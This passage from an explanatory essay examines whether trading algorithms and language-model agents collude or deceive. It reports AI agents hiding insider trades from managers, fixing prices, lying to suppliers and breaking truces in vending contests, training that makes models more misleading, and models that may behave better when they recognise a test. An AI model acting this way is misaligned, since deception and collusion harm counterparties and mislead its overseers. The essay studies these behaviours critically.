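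A simpler possibility is that heavy noise prevents the programs from learning much. With even larger noise, each speculator earned about 54.5 a round. By the model's formulas, each would have earned about 49 under competition, about 53 by choosing randomly among the permitted orders, and 55 in a perfect cartel. The programs were more cautious than random choice would have made them, but much of their profit above the competitive level could have come from the narrow range of order sizes. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues report that the bias grows when programs give more weight to recent results, which also supports their explanation.

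The index is lowest between the two extremes. The price is already too noisy to be a reliable alarm, but bad luck isn't yet severe enough to deter the programs from placing large orders. Goldstein describes this middle range as not collusive, although the paper's average index stays above zero at every level of noise.

| | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps profits up | Punishment after large price moves | Programs wrongly avoid large orders |
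| Response to a rival's large order | Both trade aggressively | None |
| Effect of more noise | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of valuing future profits more | More collusion | Almost none |

Dou and colleagues also tried a market with far fewer investors who ignore news. In theory, the market maker then concentrates on setting an accurate price, speculators have to hide their information by trading lightly, and the price becomes too noisy to monitor. The programs did stop using price triggers, even with little noise. But at the setting tested, the market maker's own estimate of the asset's value had a weight of only 0.4 per cent in the price, so a simpler explanation is that the speculators' orders were about a hundred times smaller while the noise stayed the same.

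### What collusion costs other traders

Collusion reduced price informativeness, which Dou and colleagues measure by comparing the variation in the speculators' orders with the variation in noise orders. In the example, competition leaves the price 0.33 below the asset's value. If both speculators trade an amount halfway between the competitive and cartel amounts, the gap grows by a quarter, to 0.42, while their profits rise by only about a tenth. Collusion also reduced liquidity, measured by how little an extra noise order changes the market maker's inventory.

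With low noise, each speculator earned about 54 a round, and the investors who ignore news lost about 108 in total. Most of that loss would have occurred without collusion, since competing speculators would have taken about 98. With high noise, these investors lost about 88 and the noise traders about 20. The market maker broke even in both cases.

Dou and colleagues varied the number of speculators from two to nine. Collusion eventually weakened as they added more, and prices became more informative. However, the percentage gain in profit from collusion can grow even as the collusion index falls, because competition among many traders leaves so little profit. A perfect cartel of two earns 12.5 per cent more than two competitors, while a perfect cartel of nine earns 2.8 times as much as nine competitors. With nine speculators, an index of just 0.1 would mean profits about 18 per cent above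 the competitive level, a larger gain than a perfect cartel of two makes.

### Inflating a bubble together

None of these programs misled anyone into buying. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's second project comes closer to market manipulation. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, arbitrageurs who bet against mispricing but have limited means to do so, and a few informed speculators.

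The speculators learn by reinforcement, but they also have a planning module that helps them anticipate how their trades will affect later opportunities. When good news raises the asset's value, they buy together and push the price higher than the news justifies. Trend followers buy in response, and the speculators then sell to them as the price returns to the true value. They can also do the reverse after bad news. Goldstein reports that programs using ordinary Q-learning, which react only to past results, did not behave this way.

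This coordinated pump-and-dump counts as functional deception because the speculators profit by leading trend followers to act as if the asset were worth more than it is. The speculators don't communicate with each other, and no designer told them to inflate the price.

Coordinating on a bubble is harder than coordinating on small orders, and Dou identifies two obstacles. Once the price is high, each speculator wants to sell before the others do, so a plan that suited them all at the start no longer suits any of them. For example, suppose the price is 12 above the true value, two speculators each hold five lots, and every lot sold lowers the price by 1. If they sell in step, each gains 35 over the true value of its lots. If one sells everything first, it gains 47.5 and the other gains 22.5.

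The second obstacle is that punishment is weak if no large bubble forms. A speculator might hold back during the buying stage, and the others would then have no large mispricing to punish it with. The programs overcame both problems with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, coordinating through price thresholds as the bubble develops. Goldstein says the mechanism resembles the simpler price trigger but takes more to sustain.

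The programs settled on these bubbles when trend following was strong. Mizuta's single agent also made its money from a market full of trend followers. In both cases, the strategy depends on those traders still following trends after they lose money.

Traders that learn might stop feeding bubbles once they have experienced one. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train agents in a simulated market, some with experience of a bubble and some without. The agents without that experience followed short-term price trends and made bubbles worse, while those with it traded on the asset's value and tended to suppress bubbles or sometimes prevent them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that markets could alternate between these two behaviors, with bubbles becoming more likely again as the memory of the last one fades. If trend followers learned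 like this, programs that create bubbles would gradually destroy their own source of profit, at least until that memory faded.

### Is it really collusion?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". Colluding means having a secret agreement, usually for a wrongful purpose, but Dou and colleagues say their programs have no agreement, communication or intent. Brown counts 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in 44 pages.

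Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Profits must exceed the competitive level, and each trader must be able to gain in the short term by deviating, at a cost to the others. Even competing speculators stop buying before the price reaches the asset's value, because further purchases would raise the price they pay. This restraint alone doesn't meet the definition, so the profit index counts only profits above the competitive level.

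Brown's objection is strongest when noise is high. The programs then neither monitor nor punish each other, and each is wrong about large orders. Dou and colleagues count this as collusion because it has largely the same effects on profits, liquidity and prices, though they acknowledge that Calvano and colleagues might not. But the cause matters to anyone trying to prevent it, because limiting the programs' memory could disrupt price triggers while making the learning bias worse.

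In a conference discussion that shares the paper's title, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang accepts the simulation results but questions how to apply them. Yang asks whether firms really train programs for so long, whether they have enough observations, and how a program would cope with changing market conditions. Yang also doubts that a program that behaves as a theory predicts has necessarily learned the theory's principles.

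Training took a long time, with sessions needing between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle across the experiments. At one round a second without breaks, that would take from about eight months to 1,600 years. Each round ends with the asset paying out, so an option that expired every trading day would provide only about 250 rounds a year.

Dou and colleagues reply that firms commonly train such programs in simulated markets before using them, much as developers train self-driving cars on virtual roads. This solves the problem of time, but rival firms would train their programs separately, whereas the speculators in the experiment learned alongside each other. A program that had learned to cooperate with a simulated opponent might meet a real one that behaves differently, and the experiment doesn't show whether the two would collude.

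The programs in the main experiment also used the same algorithm with the same settings. In the earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues say that this similarity helps both kinds of collusion but isn't strictly necessary. The later version includes tests in which speculators learn at different speeds. They argue that real trading programs may be alike because firms build them on similar underlying models or buy them from the same supplier. That would make collusion more likely, but it would also give investigators a common supplier to examine.

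The programs' behaviour broadly matched existing economic theory, which Yang considers good news because policies based on that theory may remain largely valid. Yang also thinks the programs' caution may be a general feature of Q-learning, and cites Colliard and colleagues' market makers as another example. Although this caution keeps prices uninformative in one market, it can make another more stable. In Yang's simulations of currency crises, Q-learning speculators attacked a currency less often and so avoided triggering crises.

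### From the laboratory to the market

An algorithm can behave differently in a real market than in a laboratory even though, as Goldstein points out, it can't distinguish between them. In the experiments, the same algorithm competes or colludes depending on whether it has access to the last price, how much noise there is and how many rivals it has, and a real market may differ from the simulated one in any of these ways. Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that measuring the effect on real markets would require simulations fitted to market data and more advanced learning methods.

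The best field evidence comes from outside finance. Firms use pricing algorithms in markets including online shopping, petrol and rental housing (Dou, 2025). In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing software around 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Profit margins rose at adopting stations with nearby competitors, but not at those without. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

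This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped each station understand its customers, since a station without competitors would have benefited too. It fits the idea that programs learn to avoid price wars, although the data don't show how the software worked. Petrol stations are also much more like Calvano and colleagues' market than like a stock exchange, because each has few local rivals and everyone can see what it charges.

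### Would collusion survive selection?

The programs in these experiments compete for profit, but there is almost no selection between them, and they change only through their own learning. Dou and colleagues keep the number of speculators fixed within each session. No speculator can run out of money, and no firm can replace a program that earns too little. Calvano and colleagues tested a market in which an extra firm entered and left at random, regardless of its profits.

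The learning bias looks vulnerable to selection between programs. Suppose both speculators buy 146 in the example, and one firm then switches to a program without the bias. The new program would buy 177, earn about 3 per cent more and reduce its rival's profit by 15 per cent, and nobody would punish it for doing so. Even with the noise at 100, the firm would need only about 12,000 rounds with each program for the difference in average profit to reach two standard errors. That is far fewer than the 20 million or more that the programs need to settle.

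In the earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues argue that a firm would be unlikely to make this switch because rivals would respond with better algorithms until hardly any profit remained. They conclude that all the firms would do better to keep similar, basic programs. But this restraint requires each firm to give up an immediate gain because it expects retaliation, which is itself a form of tacit collusion. A firm that doubts its rivals will hold back too has a strong incentive to upgrade first.

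Price-trigger collusion is harder to predict because its survival depends on what firms compare their profits with. Suppose a firm tries a program that always trades at the competitive level against a rival that uses a price trigger. After the first round, the rival would usually trade at that level too, and both would earn about 55.6. A firm that compares this with the 60.8 it used to earn would go back to the collusive program. But the competitive program earns more than its rival in the first round and about as much afterwards. If investors move their money to whichever firm has earned more, they would reward the one that broke the collusion.

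The same problem is more severe with bubbles. In the earlier example, the speculator that sells first makes 47.5 and its partner makes 22.5, so investors comparing the two would favour the one that ends the bubble early. Outsiders could also enter the market and copy it. Selection might then make large bubbles rarer without making the market honest, since a program can still profit by buying during the rise and selling before the others.

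## Do trading agents built on language models deceive under competitive pressure?

Byrd's agent needed ten simulated days of trial and error to learn when a false bid is profitable. An agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has learned from an enormous amount of text, so it can describe spoofing and say that it is illegal before placing its first order. It takes instructions in ordinary language, can give reasons for a trade and can refuse to make one. Such an agent doesn't need to discover manipulation, so the question is whether it will manipulate the market when that would help it win.

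### Language models in real trading

American investors can already let agents built on language models trade in their brokerage accounts. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that the broker Public began rolling out agents on 31 March. Robinhood opened share trading to customers' agents on 27 May, and Coinbase and SoFi launched their own products in June. Robinhood treats the agents as third-party tools and states that it doesn't control, supervise or audit them. The model's training may therefore be the main safeguard before an order reaches the market's own checks. In June seven members of Congress asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission how it would police this kind of trading. They worried, among other things, that agents trained on similar data would all make the same trades.

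Professional firms are moving more slowly. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reported in July that large American banks were giving agents roles in trading, treasury and wealth management. However, *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly half of firms had generative AI in production but few gave it much independence. The professional traders in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents might go rogue and clients value human relationships. Researchers have had to rely on simulations because there is so little independent trading by agents to study.

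### A trader with an inside tip

In the best-known early experiment, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play an investment manager under pressure to perform but with no competitors. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger, traded on it, and then hid the real reason from its manager, though nobody had told it to lie. How often it made the trade depended heavily on whether its instructions encouraged or discouraged such behaviour.

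Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, repeated the scenario with two newer models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. A language model scores every possible next word and then usually picks one partly at random, so it can produce a false answer that it scored below the true one. Shkolnikov therefore measured the scores. The manager asks whether the agent received non-public information before the announcement. The table shows how much more strongly the models favoured hiding this under different conditions.

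| Condition | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The manager doesn't already know about the tip | +33 points | +13 points |
| The agent's stated aim is to maximise returns, and hiding the tip protects the gains | +12 | +9 |
| The same aim, but hiding the tip forfeits the gains | +3 | +4 |
| The prompt suggests a cover story as well as a motive | +48 | +24 |

The first row is the best evidence of deception, since the models favoured the false answer more when it could mislead someone. But the size of this effect depended on how Shkolnikov worded the question. For Gemma, it was 59 points with one wording and 8 with another.

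The next two rows are harder to interpret. Telling the agent to maximise returns made it more secretive even when secrecy cost money, so it wasn't simply choosing the most profitable option. But the increase was larger when secrecy was profitable, and Shkolnikov's checks suggested that the models hadn't reliably registered the payoffs. In the last row, a motive alone had much less effect than a motive with a ready-made lie.

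Shkolnikov concludes that none of this shows that the model itself has a deceptive aim, because the aim or the tactic could have come from the prompt or from training data. Shkolnikov imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system makes the trade and hides it, though it has no aim of deceiving anyone.

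Competition can still spread a deceptive habit in such a system, whether the habit came from a coin toss, a prompt or a novel it was trained on. Suppose a firm runs 100 copies, each of which tosses its coins once and then always acts on the result. About 25 will trade on tips and hide it. If the copies that disclose such trades have to give back their gains, and the firm keeps whichever copies earned the most, it will keep those 25.

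Judging an agent's intent from the reasons it gives would also be risky. Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and to reply only that they were done. Every run contained the same text up to that point, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When later asked which option they had chosen, the models named different ones, and then explained choices they had only just made. An agent asked why it cancelled an order could likewise come up with its reason only after cancelling it.

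### Setting prices against a rival

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested language models in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Two copies of GPT-4 each set one firm's price for 300 rounds. Each saw recent prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for itself to read in the next round. They couldn't message each other, and their instructions didn't mention cooperation.

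The product costs 1 to make. By the model's formulas, each firm earns about 22 a round if both charge the competitive price of 1.47, and about 34 if both charge the monopoly price of 1.93. If one firm then cut its price to 1.66, it would earn about 41 for one round and its rival would earn 20.

Prices ended up above the competitive level, and the wording of the instructions made a large difference. Two versions of the instructions told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One also warned against doing anything that would undermine profitability, while the other pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The first version led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. When Fish and colleagues asked, agents given the first version were also able to state that lower prices increase sales.

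The agents seem to have set high prices partly to avoid price wars. Of about 88,000 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned price wars, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose again, it set substantially higher prices. Since so few sentences mentioned price wars, avoiding them is unlikely to be the only reason for the high prices.

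Fish and colleagues now report the same pattern with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found a weaker pattern with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model. With the first version of the instructions, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With the second version, the average price was below the competitive level.

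These agents needed no training in the market they were pricing for, whereas Dou and colleagues' programs needed at least 20 million rounds. That answers one of Yang's doubts about whether collusion could appear in practice. It also means firms could easily select among prompts, for example by trying two for a month each and keeping the one that earned more. If a firm's rival bought the same software and switched prompts at the same time, both would keep the prompt that led to high prices, although neither had asked for high prices. If the rival instead kept its price high throughout, the prompt that encouraged undercutting might earn more.

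Garra also tested ways of lowering prices. A warning in the prompt reduced overpricing but didn't end it. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits worked better, bringing prices close to the competitive level even with the first version of the instructions.

### The vending-machine contests

Andon Labs, a company in San Francisco, runs contests in which agents can lie to each other, which the pricing agents had no way to do. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, where an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and haggling with suppliers who may be adversarial. In the contest version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that each agent starts with $500 and only its final balance counts. In July's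 contest, the agents knew that their rivals were AIs but not which models they were.

Models from Anthropic have repeatedly cheated in these contests. In February, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by a later version, which joined fewer cartels but also made less money. Claude Fable 5 then returned to the old behaviour. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

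In a contest against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose price fixing. In other business simulations, both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 formed cartels, Fable 5 in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the difference between the two models is suggestive at best.

Claude Opus 5 took part in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for OpenAI's model and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Opus 5 recognised that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing up products or setting minimum prices.

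A broken truce can work much like a spoofed order. An agent offers to stop cutting prices, its rival stops cutting too, and the agent then undercuts the rival. This is functional deception if the agent gains by it, even if the agent meant to keep the truce when it made the offer.

However, the worst offender didn't win. GPT-5.6 Sol finished July's contest with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited Andon Labs' results from an earlier contest to say that GPT-5.5 had won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds. Altman was praising his own company's product, but the July result also suggests that an agent can win without being the most deceptive. Opus 4.8 suggests instead that deception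 helps, since it became more honest and less profitable.

These models differ in many ways besides honesty, so we can't tell from their balances whether lying helped. A better test would run the same model with and without the lies, as Wang and Wellman did with their spoofer. The contests also involve no selection, because a winning model doesn't gain copies or capital for the next contest. A model can also fool a supplier by stating a false quote, whereas traders on an exchange mostly see anonymous orders.

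### Language models as investors

Ordinary trading tasks have produced fewer problems. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested two Claude models as market makers in a simulated order book, and the only conduct alerts came from agents trading with themselves.

*Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, directly compares language models with Q-learning programs. The agents play investors in a mutual fund who decide whether to withdraw early. Each withdrawal leaves less for those who stay, so an investor may leave a healthy fund just because others might.

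When the fund sometimes defaulted, the Q-learning programs withdrew too often, even when the fund was strong enough that staying would have paid more. Unlucky outcomes had taught them to avoid staying, just as they taught Dou and colleagues' programs to avoid large orders. The language models calculated the average return instead and largely avoided this mistake. They had trouble when the right choice depended on what the others would do. In those cases, identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about one another, so some withdrew while others stayed. They agreed more closely when each received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund.

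This suggests that language models are less likely to fall into the kind of collusion that depends on bad luck during learning. They can still collude out of fear of retaliation, as Fish and colleagues' agents did. If agents use what they learn about a fund to guess what others will do, someone who fed them false information might also be able to start a run. Nobody in Anand and colleagues' game can feed the agents false information.

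Language models can also be the kind of trader that a pump-and-dump exploits, one that buys because the price has just risen. In simulated auctions in 2026, they predicted that recent price changes would continue, much as human traders do in similar experiments, and their markets produced bubbles. Changes to their prompts made the bubbles significantly larger or smaller, so an agent's owner could perhaps make it more cautious by rewriting a few lines of its prompt, which is much quicker than waiting for it to learn from its losses.

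### Training on what wins

The models stay the same throughout all these experiments. El and Zou (2025) come closest to testing selection in *Moloch's Bargain*, where they trained models on their own competitive successes. The tasks were selling products, campaigning for votes and attracting readers on social media, rather than trading.

For the sales task, El and Zou used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 products, and twenty simulated customers, played by another language model, picked the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model to imitate the winning pitches and the reasoning that led to them. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

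The table shows how far each trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50 per cent, and how often its messages were misleading. Another language model judged whether the messages were misleading, and El and Zou checked its judgements against human ones.

| Task and model | Gain, trained on choices | Gain, choices and comments | Misleading before | After, choices | After, choices and comments |
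|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3 | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 | 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Training made the models more persuasive in every case and more misleading in most. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches, and people preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons, which supports the gain in persuasiveness.

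El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training methods, and the 14 per cent is a rise from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of pitches. Some of the other increases also involve small numbers. If each test product received one pitch, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to about 15.

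It's also doubtful that the misleading messages won the contests. Llama's pitches gained 5.9 points with the second method, while the share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 points. Even if each extra misleading pitch turned an even contest into a certain win, together they would account for less than 0.2 points of the gain. Qwen became more misleading in sales but gained almost nothing, and Llama gained readers on social media while becoming more truthful.

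The audience's choices probably don't explain all of the largest rise, which was in Qwen's social media posts. Keeping the better of two posts can at most double the share of misleading ones, and only if a misleading post beats an honest one every time. Qwen's share rose by a factor of 2.4 after training on choices alone. Training on its own writing may have made the model less accurate. Training another copy on posts picked at random would show how much of the rise comes from competition.

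The experiment is therefore good evidence that training a model to win can make it less honest, but weaker evidence that the model becomes dishonest because dishonesty helps it win. The customers in the experiment also never find out that the watch case isn't silicone, but a trader who acts on a false order may lose money within seconds and become more suspicious.

### Would refusals survive training on profit?

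Suppose a model refuses to deceive 99 times out of 100. A trading firm has it attempt each task twice, trains it to imitate whichever attempt earned more, and repeats the process. If x is the share of attempts that are deceptive, w is the chance that a deceptive attempt earns more than an honest one, and the model copies the winners exactly, then

new share = x + x(1 − x)(2w − 1)

This is a step-by-step version of the replicator equation. If deception always wins, the deceptive share rises from 1 per cent to about 72 per cent in seven rounds. If deception wins 55 per cent of the time, the share takes about 48 rounds to reach half. If it wins less than half the time, it dies out. A model that never deceives stays honest, since training has no deception to reinforce.

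Refusals are thus most likely to last if they have no exceptions or if the training environment doesn't reward deception. Current models' refusals do seem to have exceptions. Opus 5 recognised a legal problem with price fixing but later proposed something similar, and El and Zou's models misled people despite instructions to be truthful. In both cases, further training could reinforce deception that was already present.

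How well deception pays depends partly on noise. In the low-volatility market of Tsaknaki and colleagues, one manipulative round trip would earn more than an equally noisy honest trade with zero average profit only about 52 per cent of the time, and the deceptive share would need more than 100 rounds to reach half. Comparing averages over many trades would speed this up.

The firm could also keep training the model for honesty while training it for profit. A developer can produce a more honest competitor, such as Opus 4.8, but that model also earned less. If a firm accepted such a loss, a rival that didn't care about honesty could overtake it. The formula assumes that nobody is correcting the model. That is more likely when a firm retrains an open model privately than when it rents one from a developer that checks for deception.

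Most customers of a retail broker can't retrain their agent, but they can change its prompt or switch to another model. If they choose by last year's returns, an agent that refuses a profitable but dishonest trade will look worse than one that makes it, and few customers will know why. Customers could then replace honest agents with dishonest ones without weakening any model's refusals.

### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

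Goldstein's reassurance that an algorithm doesn't know whether it is in a laboratory applies to Q-learning, whose inputs are only numbers. A language model works from text, and invented company names or a suspiciously convenient merger tip could reveal that it is in a simulation. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn's scenario has been public since 2023, so newer models may also have been trained on it.

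A model that recognises a test might behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. TechFeed reports that Anthropic described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models days before news of the model's conduct in the vending contest. Opus 5 may have recognised Anthropic's tests and behaved well for that reason, or it may have treated the contest as a game in which bluffing is fair. Anthropic's tests also may not have included a year of competition against rivals.

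Shkolnikov provides a little evidence that what a model is told about its situation affects whether it favours concealment. In one experiment, Shkolnikov told the models that the trader and its money were fictional and that their own performance would be scored separately. Both the trader's gains and the model's score had an effect, but the score's was larger, at about 6 points against 1 for Gemma and 11 against 3 for Qwen. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory, partly because the two stakes weren't equivalent.

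Researchers could learn more by running the same market with and without signs that it is artificial. If an agent can tell a trading firm's simulator from the real market, the firm may keep a version that manipulates only in the real market.

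## What do spoofing prosecutions show about real trading firms?

Court cases provide evidence that the experiments can't, such as traders' messages, programmers' testimony and accounts of who taught whom. It can show whether a profitable manipulation spread within a firm or between firms. But prosecutors collect this evidence to prove that someone intended to manipulate, and they don't need to explain why the practice lasted.

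### The program that Coscia ordered

Michael Coscia, who used false bids for 309 lots of oil to sell 17, had been a registered commodities trader since 1988. His firm had fewer than ten employees, yet prosecutors said it entered more large orders than anyone else in the world in nearly a dozen markets run by the exchange group CME, according to the Lincoln Daily News article *High-frequency trader convicted in first U.S. spoofing case*. A spoofer needs little capital because the large orders almost never trade.

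Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from the programmer Jeremiah Park. Park testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy" and pump the market, which Park took to mean getting a reaction from other algorithms. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or if any part of a large order traded, or once the small order had traded in full.

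The programs ran for about ten weeks from August 2011, placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million. Ripple, in the appeal opinion, gives the share of orders that traded:

| Exchange | Small orders filled | Large orders filled |
|---|---|---|
| CME | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| ICE | about 52% | 0.5% |

On ICE, about 3,500 of Coscia's 6,782 small orders traded, but only about 124 of his 24,814 large ones did. John Redman, a compliance director at ICE, testified that traders normally place orders of roughly the same size and cancel them at the same rate. Only 0.57 per cent of Coscia's large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

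Coscia told the CFTC that he got the idea from watching the screen, where he had noticed that more trading took place when one side of the market was larger than the other. The learning program studied by Cartea and colleagues would exploit the same pattern. A program that only tracked which of its orders traded could therefore have discovered what Coscia did, without anyone having to ask Park for a decoy.

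Several large trading firms lost money to Coscia. Witnesses described losses of $480 in 400 milliseconds at Citadel, $10,000 in an hour at Teza Technologies, and probably a few hundred thousand dollars in all at XTX Markets. These losses are far smaller than those of the book readers in Byrd's simulation. Coscia made about $28,000 per trading day across many markets, less than half what Byrd's learning agent made in a single market.

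In November 2015 a jury took about an hour to convict Coscia on all 12 counts, six of spoofing and six of commodities fraud, as the Justice Department's *High-Frequency Trader Convicted of Disrupting Commodity Futures Market* reports. His case was the first federal prosecution under the anti-spoofing law that Congress passed in 2010. The judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

On appeal, Coscia argued that the law was too vague, because high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders and nothing tangible distinguished his intent from theirs. He also argued that his orders were real, since anyone could have traded against them. Judge Ripple rejected both arguments in 2017, finding that the cancellation rules, the fill rates and Park's testimony together allowed a jury to conclude that Coscia meant to cancel the large orders when he placed them.

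The case shows one firm keeping a profitable program. Prosecutors said it tripled Coscia's earnings from $150,000 a month, according to Newser. But there is no sign that other firms adopted the same strategy. Coscia accounted for 96 per cent of all cancellations in Brent crude futures on ICE during those two months, and Redman found nobody else with such different cancellation rates for small and large orders. Citadel, Teza and XTX surely had programmers who could have built something similar. They may have been unable to tell from the public order book what Coscia was doing, or may have understood it and obeyed the law.

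### Sarao and his programmer

Navinder Sarao traded S&P 500 index futures from his parents' house in west London. In April 2015, US authorities charged him with manipulation that they said had contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. A Chicago trader had noticed the pattern in market data and reported it to the CFTC. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016 and agreed to forfeit about $12.9 million. In 2020, after he helped prosecutors with other cases, a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

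Sarao had asked a software company run by Jitesh Thakkar to add a feature to his trading program that kept his orders at the back of the queue. Whenever another trader's order arrived behind one of Sarao's, the program slightly changed the size of Sarao's order. His order then lost its place, and other people's orders at the same price would trade first.

Prosecutors charged Thakkar in 2018 with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing. At the 2019 trial, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy. The jury couldn't agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped them.

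Park and Thakkar both wrote code that helped a client avoid having large orders filled. Park could testify about what the client had said the orders were for, but prosecutors failed to convince every juror that Thakkar knew the purpose of his client's orders. It should be even harder to hold a programmer responsible for behaviour that a program found itself, when the programmer only told it to make money, than for a feature that a client requested.

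Sarao used his method for about five years, much longer than Coscia used his. He had complained to the exchange about manipulation by high-frequency traders, so he may have believed he was copying his competitors, although that would not show that they were spoofing.

### Colleagues who taught one another

The best evidence that spoofing can spread comes from JPMorgan's precious metals desk. The Justice Department's *Former J.P. Morgan Precious Metals Traders Sentenced to Prison* describes a scheme that lasted more than eight years, involved tens of thousands of trading sequences and cost other traders over $10 million.

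In September 2020 the bank agreed to pay $920 million to settle claims that its traders had manipulated precious metals and US Treasury markets. In August 2022 a jury convicted Michael Nowak, the former head of the desk, and Gregg Smith, its top gold trader, of spoofing, fraud and attempted price manipulation. Smith received two years in prison and Nowak a year and a day. A jury later convicted Christopher Jordan, another trader on the desk, of wire fraud. The Justice Department said that four of Jordan's former colleagues had already been convicted.

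One of those four, John Edmonds, pleaded guilty in 2018. He admitted learning to spoof from more senior traders and doing it hundreds of times with the knowledge and consent of his immediate supervisors. The law firm Quinn Emanuel recounts that co-workers testified at Nowak and Smith's trial that the defendants had taught them the method.

Traders also took the method from one bank to another. Smith joined JPMorgan when it bought Bear Stearns in 2008. A former Bear Stearns colleague of his went to Bank of Nova Scotia instead, and later admitted spoofing at both banks. At Deutsche Bank, a junior trader testified to learning the practice from two senior colleagues, James Vorley and Cedric Chanu, whose convictions a federal appeals court upheld in 2022. Edward Bases and John Pacilio, two senior metals traders at Bank of America, spoofed together in 2010 and 2011 and at times separately before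 and after that (*United States v. Bases*, 7th Cir. 2023).

In November 2019 Tower Research Capital, a high-speed trading firm based in New York, agreed to pay $67.4 million over spoofing by three former traders. The three worked on the same team and placed thousands of false orders in US stock index futures between March 2012 and December 2013. One of them, Kamaldeep Gandhi, admitted conspiring to spoof at Tower and then at a second firm.

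Traders kept spoofing for years and new people took it up, so the practice had two of the features that selection needs. It spread through training and job changes, which fits the earlier argument that outsiders can't easily copy false orders by watching the market.

It's less clear that spoofing spread because it was profitable. A junior trader may copy a senior one out of deference, and would copy a useless habit just as readily. To find out whether profit was the reason, someone would have to compare the profits, pay or promotion of traders who spoofed with those of similar traders who didn't, and a criminal court has no reason to do so. Nowak ran the desk, but nothing in these court records shows that he got that position because of spoofing. The $10 million in losses works out at little more than $1 million a year, a modest sum for a desk at one of the world's largest banks. Traders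 could have kept spoofing because each false order seemed to help a little, without anyone measuring what it added.

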